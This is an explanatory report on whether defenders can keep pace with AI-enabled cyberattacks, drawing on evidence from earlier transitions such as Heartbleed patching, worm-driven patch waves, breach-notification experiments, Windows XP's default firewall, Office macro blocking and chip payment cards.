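# Can defenders adapt to AI-enabled cyberattacks? Evidence from earlier security transitions

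## The claim that defenders adapt, and what it depends on

Much of computer security consists of repairs made after someone finds a way to abuse a system and word gets out. Software makers fix the mistake, banks add a check to their payments, and public agencies warn people about the trick. AI systems can now find software mistakes, write programs that exploit them, and imitate people in text, voice and video. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the repairs can keep up. Two ordinary cases show how the repairs work and introduce most of the terms needed to follow the disagreement.

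### An intrusion and a deception

In the mid-1990s two popular web-server packages came with phf, a program that let visitors look up names and telephone numbers in an organisation's staff directory. Its programmers had not filtered out all harmful input, so an outsider could use it to run commands on the server. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An *exploit* is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

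Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, traced the phf flaw through the records of the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that collects reports of break-ins. Jennifer Myers published the details on a security mailing list in February 1996. Telling others that a flaw exists is called *disclosure*, and hers was public rather than private, which would have meant telling only the software's maker. Within weeks, IBM and two response teams had issued advice on correcting the problem. A software change that removes a flaw is called a *patch*, and the people who release it are usually not the people who have to install it. In June someone released a script that automated the attack. Reported break-ins climbed steeply only in August, six months after the correction came out, and continued until November 1998.

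Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before any fix exists, and the flaw is then called a *zero-day*. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* traces the name to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. The *time to exploit* is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw, so it is negative for a zero-day.

Attackers can deceive people without exploiting a software flaw. For example, an attacker might read an employee's social media posts, write them a plausible message, and use the password they give away in reply. Deceiving a person to gain access or money is called *social engineering*, and doing it by message is called *phishing*. A software patch can't fix an employee's vulnerability to deception. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal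 Technology* (2025). They list mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and training as defences.

### The claim at full strength

The strongest version of the claim is that attacks become less effective as they are used. An attack does the most harm while defenders don't know about it. Using it exposes it, publicity prompts repairs, and before long it costs more to run than it earns. Lohn (2025) gives the technical reason in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which is that one or a few simple defensive changes can often make an offensive tool useless. This puts pressure on attackers to use their tools while they still work. Even a routine update can accidentally disable an attack.

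Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Its stealth, *s*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now; its persistence, *a*, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker holds it back. The attacker waits until the stakes reach some threshold. If *q* is the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the discount on next year's gains, the exploit is worth

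V = qG / [1 − wa + qw(a − s)].

In the worked example, the stakes each year are set by the roll of a die, *w* is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If persistence is 10%, the attacker does best to strike at once, however low the stakes. If it is 80%, the attacker does best to wait until the stakes are at least 3, and if it is 100%, until they are at least 4.

The model assumes that exploits wear out, though, and Axelrod and Iliev say that both probabilities depend on how vigilant the target is. They point to Chinese espionage against US companies, which continued even though victims often discovered it, because many targets had not installed patches for known flaws. They also observe that the stakes for thieves of credit card data hardly vary from year to year. Such an attacker should use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible, and has no reason to stop just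 because the flaw becomes public if unpatched targets remain.

### Five steps

For the claim to hold, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the attack.
2. Someone devises a remedy.
3. The owners of the affected systems deploy it.
4. People change their behaviour where the remedy depends on them.
5. Attackers fail to find an equally good substitute.

The claim fails if any one of these conditions fails, but their relative importance varies from case to case. A phone that updates itself requires almost no action from its owner, while a defence against phishing may depend mostly on whether an accounts clerk phones to check a request.

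Defenders can take most of a year to notice that attackers are exploiting a flaw. *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) describes a study that searched records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files exploiting flaws that had since become public. The researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used this way. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. The method could not detect attacks on flaws that never became public.

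The same study complicates the first half of the claim, because the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. A more defensible version would be that a secret exploit is most dangerous to the few targets its owner picks, including careful ones, while a public exploit is dangerous to everyone who has not yet repaired the flaw. Fast repair mainly limits the mass attacks that follow disclosure.

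In the 1990s cases, fixes were easier to develop than to deploy. Arbaugh and colleagues examined three flaws, one in phf and the others in widely used mail and internet-address software. For each, a patch was available at least a month before sites reported break-ins. They had expected intrusions to peak around the patch's release and then decline, but intrusions surged after the attack was automated, long after the patch was available. They concluded that almost all the reported intrusions were preventable. The sample may be unrepresentative, because victims chose whether to report and the study covered the three flaws with the most incidents, which would exclude flaws that quickly stopped causing them. Still, it shows that a known attack with a known remedy can keep working for years when the remedy isn't deployed.

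The hardest step to observe is whether attackers find a substitute. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* hypothesizes that attackers who work at scale keep only one reliable exploit for each version of a program. If so, defenders who cannot update their software, as with some industrial control systems, can gain substantial protection by filtering out that one attack. If attackers hold several exploits, defenders need the full update. Lohn thinks AI could make finding a substitute either harder or easier. Faster discovery and patching of flaws would shorten the life of every exploit, but this would not matter to attackers who could also produce new ones on demand.

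### A simple model of exposure

The third step lends itself to arithmetic. What follows is an illustration with invented values, and real patching is messier and varies a good deal between products and organisations. Suppose a maker releases a patch on day 0. The share of systems still vulnerable *t* days later is

f(t) = p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h).

Here *p* is the share of systems that nobody will ever patch, and the *patch half-life*, *h*, is the time it takes to patch half of the rest. If *p* = 0.1, *h* = 30 days and attacks begin after 63 days, the exponent is −2.1, the second term is 0.9 × 0.23, and 31% of systems are still unpatched. If attacks begin after 5 days instead, 90% are still unpatched.

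| Half-life | Never patched | Vulnerable on day 5 | Day 63 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | 90% | 31% | 10% |
| 15 days | 10% | 81% | 15% | 10% |
| 7 days | 10% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 days | 5% | 90% | 27% | 5% |

Faster patching lowers the middle of the curve but not the floor, *p*. The floor falls only if owners who would otherwise never have patched do so, or if owners switch off their old machines. The systems at and near the floor are the *long tail*.

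Apart from the floor, exposure depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If attackers cut their time to exploit from 63 days to 5, defenders must therefore cut the half-life by the same factor, from 30 days to about 2.4, to keep exposure at 31%. A head start for defenders has the opposite effect because it adds days to *t*.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) had described a similar pattern in *Crypto-Gram*, without the algebra. He plotted the danger from a flaw against time, called the area under the graph the window of exposure, and noted that the danger falls but never returns to zero. In the illustration, with a 30-day half-life, the tenth of systems that are never patched account for nearly half of that area over the first year. Halving the half-life raises their share to about 65%, because the other systems are patched sooner.

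The model treats a hospital and a hobbyist's web page as equal, and it doesn't account for owners who block an attack without patching. For a zero-day, the curve has not yet begun to fall, so every system that runs the software is vulnerable. The model fits phishing poorly because there is no release date and trained employees can forget what they learned.

### Who argues what

In the debate about AI, adaptation means more than patching. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking the capability's existence and spread as given. They argue that controls on the models will weaken as training gets cheaper and more groups can build them. They class adaptive measures as avoidance, defence or remedy. Against targeted phishing, for example, a company can make its staff's names and contact details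 harder to find (avoidance), train staff and limit who may open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies risks, chooses and implements responses, and measures the results. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going resilience, and they do not assume that the cycle runs by itself. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. In the exposure model, all three would appear as a long half-life or a high floor.

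Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident, and they draw a stronger policy conclusion. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so they want the main defences placed in the mail systems, browsers and networks where attacks arrive. They think AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems and fix what they find. They therefore favour resilience over policies that restrict who may have powerful AI. They use "resilience" to mean limiting both the likelihood and the severity of harm after a shock.

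Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents are the internet worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, and the automated bug-finding tools that came later. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, they recall that defenders beat the worms through rewards for reporting flaws, better operating systems, automated testing and better patching, not by restricting access to computers. The bug-finding tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them to good effect. This is probably the best historical case for the claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor qualify it. The early transition was painful, with teenagers able to bring down leading commercial websites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, can start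 using AI without a slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument therefore depends on investment that they say governments have been bad at making.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, is more cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For cyberattacks, their examples include stronger sign-in checks, networks divided to limit an intruder's movement, offline backups and incident reporting. They judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, but there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-enabled harms. They also regard the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain, and they see a reason for underinvestment, since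 whoever invests in resilience bears the costs while the benefits spread across society.

Measuring a whole country's readiness is harder still. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for it, including organisations' patch adoption rates, which they count as part of the capacity to cope with a shock. When they tried the framework on Australia, they could find no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also had no baseline for deciding how much resilience would be enough.

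## How quickly known flaws are patched

The exposure model used invented half-lives and floors. Measured values come mostly from researchers who scan the internet after a serious flaw becomes public, count the systems that still have it, and repeat the scan for weeks. In most of these studies, attentive owners patch within hours or days, then patching almost stops, and a long tail of systems stays vulnerable for months or years. Researchers disagree about what share of systems is still vulnerable when patching slows, and about whether anything can lower it.

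### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory in reply. That memory could hold passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity.

The OpenSSL project published the flaw and the patch together on 7 April 2014. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, had found the flaw on 21 March, and Google protected its own servers before the announcement. So did Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web traffic for other companies. Several makers of operating systems got less than a day's notice. Ubuntu and the network-equipment makers Cisco and Juniper were among those that got none.

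In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the repairs for two months. They sent each server a harmless malformed message that vulnerable software answers and repaired software ignores. Their first scan came two days after the announcement, so they reconstructed the first hours from press statements and another researcher's scan. At least 44 of the 100 most visited websites had been vulnerable, and five still were after 22 hours. After 48 hours, the most popular site still vulnerable ranked 689th.

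Smaller sites patched more slowly, though not by much at first. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the top-million sites offering encrypted connections (HTTPS) were initially vulnerable. Two days later the share was 11%, which implies a patch half-life of about two days or less. The decline continued for about two weeks and then nearly stopped. On 4 June, almost two months after disclosure, 3% were still vulnerable.

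The 3% figure sounds small partly because most HTTPS sites in the top million may never have had the flaw. The same sites make up between 6% and 13% of those that did have it, and 27% of those that had not patched in the first two days. Published patching rates often differ only because they use different denominators. The researchers estimate that the scans also missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, because connections that timed out were counted as safe.

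Across the whole internet, about two million HTTPS servers were vulnerable two days after disclosure. More than half of them were in ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting companies or cloud providers. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% because a few of these companies patched their servers. A few administrators can therefore sharply change the overall patching rate. The vulnerable systems also included 74 kinds of devices and software packages, among them printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants.

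The first recorded probes for the flaw came 21 and a half hours after disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues, who recorded traffic at two research institutes and a decoy server, counted 5,948 attempts from 692 addresses by the end of April. Two-thirds of the attempts came from a single public service that let people test whether a site was vulnerable, so the total overstates the number of attacks. Seven sources succeeded against 12 real machines. The researchers found no attempts before disclosure, but their stored traffic covered only four networks and some of the preceding two years. The largest sites finished patching at about the time the probing began, while almost everybody else was still exposed.

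Patching alone was not enough, because an attacker who had already copied a server's private key could still impersonate the site. Owners also needed to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the signed file that ties a key to a website's name) and revoke the old one. Of the top-million sites still vulnerable on the second day, 73% patched within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificates gave them no added protection.

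In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues included sites that had patched early, which they identified from traces of the software version. The result was better but still poor. Three weeks after disclosure, owners had not replaced 73% of the affected certificates and had not revoked 87%. Revocations dropped at weekends, including the first weekend after the announcement.

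Durumeric and colleagues suspect that owners skipped the work because they could not know whether anyone had taken their key. They compared the response to Heartbleed with the response to a 2008 mistake in Debian, a version of Linux, which had made keys easy to guess, so every affected key was certainly unsafe. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than they had dealt with the Debian mistake but replaced their certificates more slowly, so patching speed alone did not show how quickly they completed the remedy.

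### Ordinary computers

Scanning can detect unpatched servers because they respond to connections from anyone, but it cannot detect an unpatched browser or document reader on a laptop. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, instead used records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had installed Symantec's security software and agreed to share data. The study used the program files each computer downloaded between 2008 and 2012 to determine when a patched version replaced a vulnerable one. It covered 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs.

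Software makers were fairly quick, with patching beginning within a week of disclosure for 77% of the flaws and within 30 days for 92%. The programs came mostly from large companies, which often coordinate the announcement with the fix. Open-source projects seem to take longer. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, searched the change records of 9,800 projects for mentions of publicly listed flaws and found a median of 34 days to the final fix. After 150 days, a flaw still had a 20% chance of remaining. Their sample left out repairs that took more than a year and repairs whose records did not mention the flaw, so actual repair times could be longer or shorter.

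Installing the patches took far longer than writing them. Nappa and colleagues grouped flaws that shared a patch and took the median time for each program:

| Program | Days until half the computers had the patch | Days until 90% had it | Share of patches that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
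| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| QuickTime | 268 | 997 | 7% |
| Wireshark | never | never | 0% |

The medians in the third column cover only the patches that reached 90%, which for Firefox was fewer than four in ten. Firefox's shorter median therefore doesn't show that its patches generally reach 90% sooner than Chrome's.

Chrome, which updated itself from its first version, had the shortest half-life. In the other programs, versions that updated silently also spread faster than those that waited for the user, reaching half the computers in a median of 27 days rather than 41. Expertise helped as well, but patching was still slow. On the 369 computers whose software suggested that a security analyst used them, the median was 18 days, against 45 for everyone.

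An earlier study had found that 97% of active copies of Chrome were up to date within 21 days of a release, whereas Nappa and colleagues found that patches took 246 days to reach 90%. They attribute the gap to copies that people had installed but stopped using. The earlier study missed these because it counted browsers as they visited Google. Unused copies still matter if an attacker can reach them, and Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two ways to do so. They also note that many machines had other protections, such as anti-virus software, so attacks on unpatched programs did not always succeed.

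The study could date the first known exploit for 54 of the flaws. When those exploits were recorded, the median share of computers still vulnerable was 86%. Databases tend to record exploits late, so the median share already patched when the exploits actually appeared was at most 14%. The data predate widespread silent updating, and present-day browsers probably do better. The figures still show how few computers defenders have patched when an exploit appears within weeks.

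A flaw can also sit in several programs. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and the second maker's patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and as many as 118 days after. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was the same problem on a much larger scale. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that records events and that programmers had built into a great many Java programs. An organisation that had bought one of these programs had to discover that it contained Log4j, and then often had to wait for the program's maker to release a new version. A single half-life for the Log4j patch would have to average over all those separate waits.

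### A second wave when the attack arrives

On 30 July 2002 the OpenSSL developers announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server. They released patches the same day, and the main free operating systems had updates within about two days. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, studied who installed them. He searched Google for 10,000 random dictionary words together with "https" and kept the sites that reported running OpenSSL, which left 891 servers. Twice a day he sent each one a harmless test that patched software would reject. He expected these administrators to do better than average because they had chosen to run security software.

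After a week, 23% had fixed their servers. After two weeks it was still less than a third, and after three weeks the line was nearly flat. Rescorla fitted a curve to the percentage still vulnerable on day *t*:

V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60.

This model has the same form as the exposure model. Its exponent implies a patch half-life of 6.3 days, but the model also has a floor of 60% unpatched, so the half-life does not apply to most of the servers in this sample.

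On 13 September, 45 days after the patch, an administrator reported that a worm, soon known as Slapper, had broken into his machine through the flaw. Almost 60% of the sample was still vulnerable when the worm appeared, and its arrival set off a second burst of patching. The curve that Rescorla fitted to this burst levels off with about 33% of the servers still vulnerable. In *Due Diligence?* (2002), a post announcing the study on the technology site Slashdot, he also wrote that a third of the servers were vulnerable two weeks after news of the worm.

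Some of the 60% could therefore still be protected. News of the worm travelled through the same channels as news of the flaw, so it is unlikely that all the latecomers had been unaware of the flaw. Rescorla thinks many administrators were waiting to see whether an exploit would appear. That is defensible, because patches can break things. The first corrected version of OpenSSL contained safety checks that let an outsider crash the server, and the developers had to issue two more versions within about ten days. The easiest precaution was to switch off an obsolete protocol. This took a small edit to a settings file and would have removed the danger, but only five servers consistently showed signs of it. More than 90% of the notices from operating-system suppliers did not mention that only this protocol was affected.

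Operators who had kept their software up to date were more likely to patch. Of the servers running the latest OpenSSL version when the flaw became public, 70% had the fix within four weeks, while none of those running the oldest versions did. Large hosting companies patched faster than small operators. On day 27, 15% of the servers in the largest group, all at the hosting company Verio, were vulnerable, compared with 71% of those in groups of one to four.

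Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, had produced a similar pattern. Nappa and colleagues recount a study by Moore and colleagues, who checked daily random samples of the originally infected machines to see whether they had been patched. Although these machines had already been infected once, patching was slow until the worm began to spread again two weeks later, and then it surged. Sean Donelan (2004) called this pattern the 40/40 rule on a mailing list for North American network operators: about 40% of vulnerable systems are patched before an exploit appears, and about 40% after. He based the rule on experience, not measurement. Rescorla's figures, for a different worm, were roughly 40% before it and a little over a quarter after.

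A second wave of patching reduces the share of machines left unpatched, but it begins only once an attack has claimed its first victims. It also depends on the attack being easy to notice. The Slapper and Code Red worms were noticed because they spread, whereas a careful intruder gives other owners no reason to hurry.

WannaCry, a worm that locked the files on infected Windows computers and demanded payment, spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Most Windows machines had received patches quickly for years. A study of 300 million users of Microsoft's update service, which Nappa and colleagues summarise, found that 80% received a patch within 24 hours of its release. But an update service's logs cover only the machines that request updates from it. Nappa and colleagues note that administrators of company networks commonly switched off automatic updates,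 often to control the timing. A worm can spread through the machines missing from these logs, so fast patching on most computers did not prevent a very large outbreak.

### Whether a direct warning helps

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, patching had stalled and hundreds of thousands of servers were still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues then tested whether notifying the people responsible would help. They excluded embedded devices, such as printers and firewalls, because the owners often had no patch to install, and two large organisations that did not manage the machines registered to them. For the remaining 150,000 or so servers, they looked up an email address for each network and split the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide.

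The second group served as a control until 7 May. After one day, 20.6% of the first group had started patching, against 10.8% of the second. After eight days, the first group's rate was 39.5%, which was 47% higher than the second group's 26.8%. The second group caught up after it received its own messages, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the messages caused the difference. It is weaker evidence of how many machines were patched as a result, because the researchers counted a contact as having reacted if at least one machine on its list was patched. The experiment also cannot show how long the benefit lasts, since no group went without a message after 7 May. The warnings may have persuaded people who would never have acted, or only hurried people who would have acted later.

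A small survey suggests how the notifications worked. All 17 operators who answered already knew about Heartbleed and said they had taken some steps, but they had missed particular machines or had customers whose machines they did not control. The list of addresses was probably the useful part of the message for them. Those who chose to answer may well be more diligent than the rest, though, and over 77% of contacts never replied. Of those who did not reply, 59% had still patched something after three weeks.

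Later experiments found smaller effects for less famous problems. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues tested warnings about weak or faulty encryption settings on websites. They sent some through a Google service for site owners and others to the contacts in the public register of domain names. They randomly assigned sites to groups of 1,000 and watched them for 56 days. For the kinds of problem where they detected an effect, a warned site was between 1.25 and 1.56 times as likely to fix the problem as an unwarned one. Few sites fixed anything unprompted, so the researchers put the gain at about 10% of the sites in each group. Varying the subject lines and explanations, and translating messages for some recipients, made no detectable difference. Delivery was a larger obstacle, as earlier studies they review had found, with only 5% to 15% of recipients reading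 the message.

Healthcare had the weakest response. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in October 2025 for three kinds of medical system: servers for X-rays and other images, systems that pass messages between hospital departments, and newer web-based services for patient records. Many gave out patient data without requiring a password, and 1,373 ran software with published flaws, including 397 image servers that ran a version vulnerable to two severe flaws listed in 2022. The researchers asked a national computer emergency team to handle the warnings, but it replied that this was not its responsibility, so they wrote to 550 addresses about 5,806 machines themselves.

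Brüggemann and colleagues repeated the scans after four weeks. The number of exposed image servers had fallen by 1.6%, messaging systems by 3.7%, and record services by 15.1%. They conclude that the warnings achieved little, but their data can't establish this as firmly as a controlled experiment would, because there was no unwarned group and the totals mix repairs with ordinary turnover. Among the image servers, 3,004 had disappeared from their addresses and 2,854 had appeared at new ones, many of them probably the same machines with changed addresses. Some of the disappearances could be real repairs. The largest percentage fall, among the record services, came from the smallest set, in which 228 machines disappeared and 163 appeared.

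Only 26 people answered the questionnaire, and nearly all of them indicated that the system was online deliberately. Thirteen volunteered that theirs was a decoy, set up to attract and record attackers. Of the 22 who answered a question about changes, only four said they had reconfigured anything. An owner who has overlooked a server can act on a list of addresses, but one who believes the server belongs online needs a reason to change his mind, and in a hospital may also need a new network design rather than a patch. Heartbleed had a patch ready to install, and weeks of news coverage had already given people reasons to install it. Warnings therefore seem able to speed up repairs that people already intend to make, but to have much less effect on the rest of the plateau.

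### Patching in 2026

Recent figures on patching inside organisations come from a yearly study of security breaches by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. The 2026 edition tracks flaws in the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to full patching rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had about 50% more KEV flaws to fix than a year earlier.

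"Fully" is a strict standard, so an organisation that has patched 990 of its 1,000 affected computers does not count towards the 26%. The 43 days is therefore not comparable with Rescorla's 6.3 or Chrome's 15, which are times to reach the halfway point. It can also describe only the cases in which organisations finished patching, because a median over all the flaws would not exist when three-quarters of them remained partly open. The table of desktop programs had the same problem. A typical KEV flaw takes longer than 43 days to patch fully, and many are still not fully patched.

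The KEV catalog holds only the small share of published flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations have every reason to patch these first, so the rest probably wait longer. However, patching rates, like the exposure model, count every machine equally and don't account for attacks blocked without patching. The fall from 38% to 26% is therefore a poor measure of how much more danger organisations are in.

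The fall in the share of KEV flaws fixed, from 38% to 26%, points to a limit on how much patching organisations can do more than to growing carelessness. An organisation with 100 KEV flaws to fix in the earlier year would have fixed 38. With 50% more flaws in the later year, it would have fixed 26% of 150, or 39. This estimate is crude because it applies an overall percentage to a median organisation, but it suggests that defenders completed about as many repairs as before. If the limit is real, the completion rate will keep falling for as long as the number of exploited flaws grows faster than the staff and tools available to fix them.

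## Safer defaults, and where attackers went next

Patches and warnings rely on the owner of each machine to act, and many owners never do. A software maker can instead change its product's *defaults*, the settings it arrives with. This is a common form of *hardening*, which means changing systems so that whole kinds of attack fail or do less damage, whether or not anyone knows of a particular flaw.

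### Why one default can outdo many patches

Suppose a conscientious owner installs nine patches out of ten in time. If the lapses are independent, the chance that this owner is never exposed over 20 serious flaws is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If attackers can reach those flaws only by opening a connection to the computer from outside, a firewall that refuses such connections blocks attacks on all 20, including flaws nobody has found yet. The owner has to switch it on only once, or not at all if it is on by default.

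A default can lower the floor in the exposure model because it also protects people who would never have patched. But it lowers the floor only for the attacks it blocks. A firewall, for example, doesn't stop people from typing their passwords into a fake website.

Owners could make most of these changes themselves, but few do. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that security features were hard to find and that people often ignored them for fear of breaking something. Nearly all the OpenSSL administrators Rescorla studied also skipped the small settings change that would have protected them.

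Automatic updating is also a default, and it helps explain why Chrome's patches spread so much faster than those of other desktop programs. But it also spreads a software maker's mistakes as quickly as its fixes. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Administrators who turn off automatic updates reduce this risk but accept longer exposure to known flaws.

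### The firewall in Windows XP

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in mid-July. The victims' only mistake was not installing the patch. Windows XP had included a firewall since its release in 2001, but owners had to find it and turn it on. Blaster started spreading on a Monday evening, and by that Thursday Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that Microsoft would turn the firewall on by default in new copies.

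Computers already in use had to wait a year for Service Pack 2, a large free update that Microsoft released in August 2004. It turned the firewall on by default, closed network ports except while a program was using them, and reduced the part of Windows that Blaster had attacked. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert, warned that the changes might harm some programs and told people to back up their data first. Microsoft had also planned to turn on automatic updates by default, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, but the released version asked the owner to choose.

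People still had to install the service pack, so adoption was gradual. By July 2005 Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies, equal to 58.8% of the estimated 371 million Windows XP installations (Bekker, 2005, *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent*), though not every copy was necessarily installed. More than a year after the release, a Microsoft executive put the install rate at just under 70%. eWeek reported that it was about 75% in Japan, Germany and France, but only in the 50s in Spain and Korea. Adoption was slow compared with that of a browser patch, but owners who installed the service pack once kept the firewall through every later worm.

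Microsoft's infection statistics are consistent with safer defaults reducing infections. In a summary of its fifth Security Intelligence Report, Microsoft observed that computers with higher service packs had lower infection rates, on both desktop and server versions of Windows. In Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report 7*, Windows Vista, the successor to XP, had lower infection rates than XP at every service-pack level. The ordering held in the second half of 2009, in data from around 500 million computers, according to eWeek's *Microsoft's Security Report Finds Enterprises Vulnerable to Worms* (2010).

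It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the firewall. Computers were not randomly assigned to versions, and people who install service packs probably take more care in other ways. The service pack also contained all the earlier patches. The ordering is therefore good evidence that the changes together helped, but weak evidence about any one of them.

Attackers meanwhile turned to what the firewall let through. In the same summary, Microsoft noted that they were increasingly targeting applications that run in a browser. A firewall that refuses incoming connections doesn't block a web page the user has requested. Worms also remained a problem inside companies, where computers have to accept connections from one another to share files. WannaCry spread through such connections in 2017.

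### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Offices use macros to automate spreadsheets, and criminals have used them to spread malicious software since the 1990s. Usually, the attacker sent a document that looked important, and the recipient had to click a button to enable its macros.

Microsoft decided to remove that button for files from the internet. It announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro (XL4) in October 2021, and on the main kind (VBA) in February 2022. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet, and Office now blocks VBA macros in labelled files unless the user takes several deliberate steps. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft suspended the block in early July 2022 and resumed it later that month.

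The email security company Proofpoint measured the effect by counting campaigns, meaning sets of malicious messages that its researchers had analysed by hand. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (Proofpoint, 2022) reports that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reported a fall from just under 70 campaigns in the first month to just over 21 in the last.

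Much of this fall came before the VBA block had reached most users, so attackers seem to have responded to the announcement. Proofpoint also warns that a single gang can noticeably change the numbers. Use of XL4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active, and dropped when that group changed its methods in April. Later figures still suggest that the decline was real. Computer Weekly (2023) reported that macros had barely appeared in Proofpoint's 2023 data after nearly six months. IBM, which counted spam emails rather than campaigns, found 93% fewer with VBA documents than a year earlier.

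Attackers moved to other file types. Proofpoint found that the number of campaigns using either container files, which hold other files inside them, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% over the same nine months. Containers appealed to attackers because Windows labelled the outer file but not the document inside. Campaigns using shortcut files rose by 1,675%, but from a small base. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce that figure.

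None of the substitutes lasted as macros had. Cybersecurity Dive reports that HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious file inside a web page attachment, took off in June 2022, peaked in October and came back in February 2023, and that several groups started using PDF attachments in December 2022. IBM also describes short-lived campaigns with OneNote files. By 2025 attackers were heavily using ClickFix, in which a false error message or security check persuades the visitor to run a harmful command. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) lists password stealers and remote-control software among the results. Of the breaches that Microsoft's incident responders investigated for its 2025 report, 28% started with phishing or social engineering and 18% with unpatched web systems.

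### Chip payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. American banks and shops were slow to pay for the new cards and terminals. In October 2015 the card networks began assigning the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted chips. This gave both sides a financial reason to switch, though shops did not replace their terminals overnight.

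According to Visa (2019), the number of US storefronts accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million, or 80% of the total, in June 2019. Losses from counterfeit cards were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at shops that had completed the upgrade to chip cards, and 62% lower across all US shops.

Both numbers come from Visa, which has an interest in the result, and they cover only its own cards. In an earlier update, Visa (2017) counted a shop as fully chip-enabled if chip cards in chip readers made up 75% of its in-person payment volume, which excludes shops that had bought terminals but seldom used them. The 62% is the better measure of what the country gained.

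Displacement may explain part of the gap between 87% and 62%. If upgraded shops had accounted for 80% of counterfeit losses in 2015, their improvement alone would have cut the national total by 70%. The total fell by only 62%, so losses at the other shops would have had to rise by 38%. The 80% is a guess based on the share of storefronts, but it would make sense for counterfeiters to look for shops where a copied stripe still worked.

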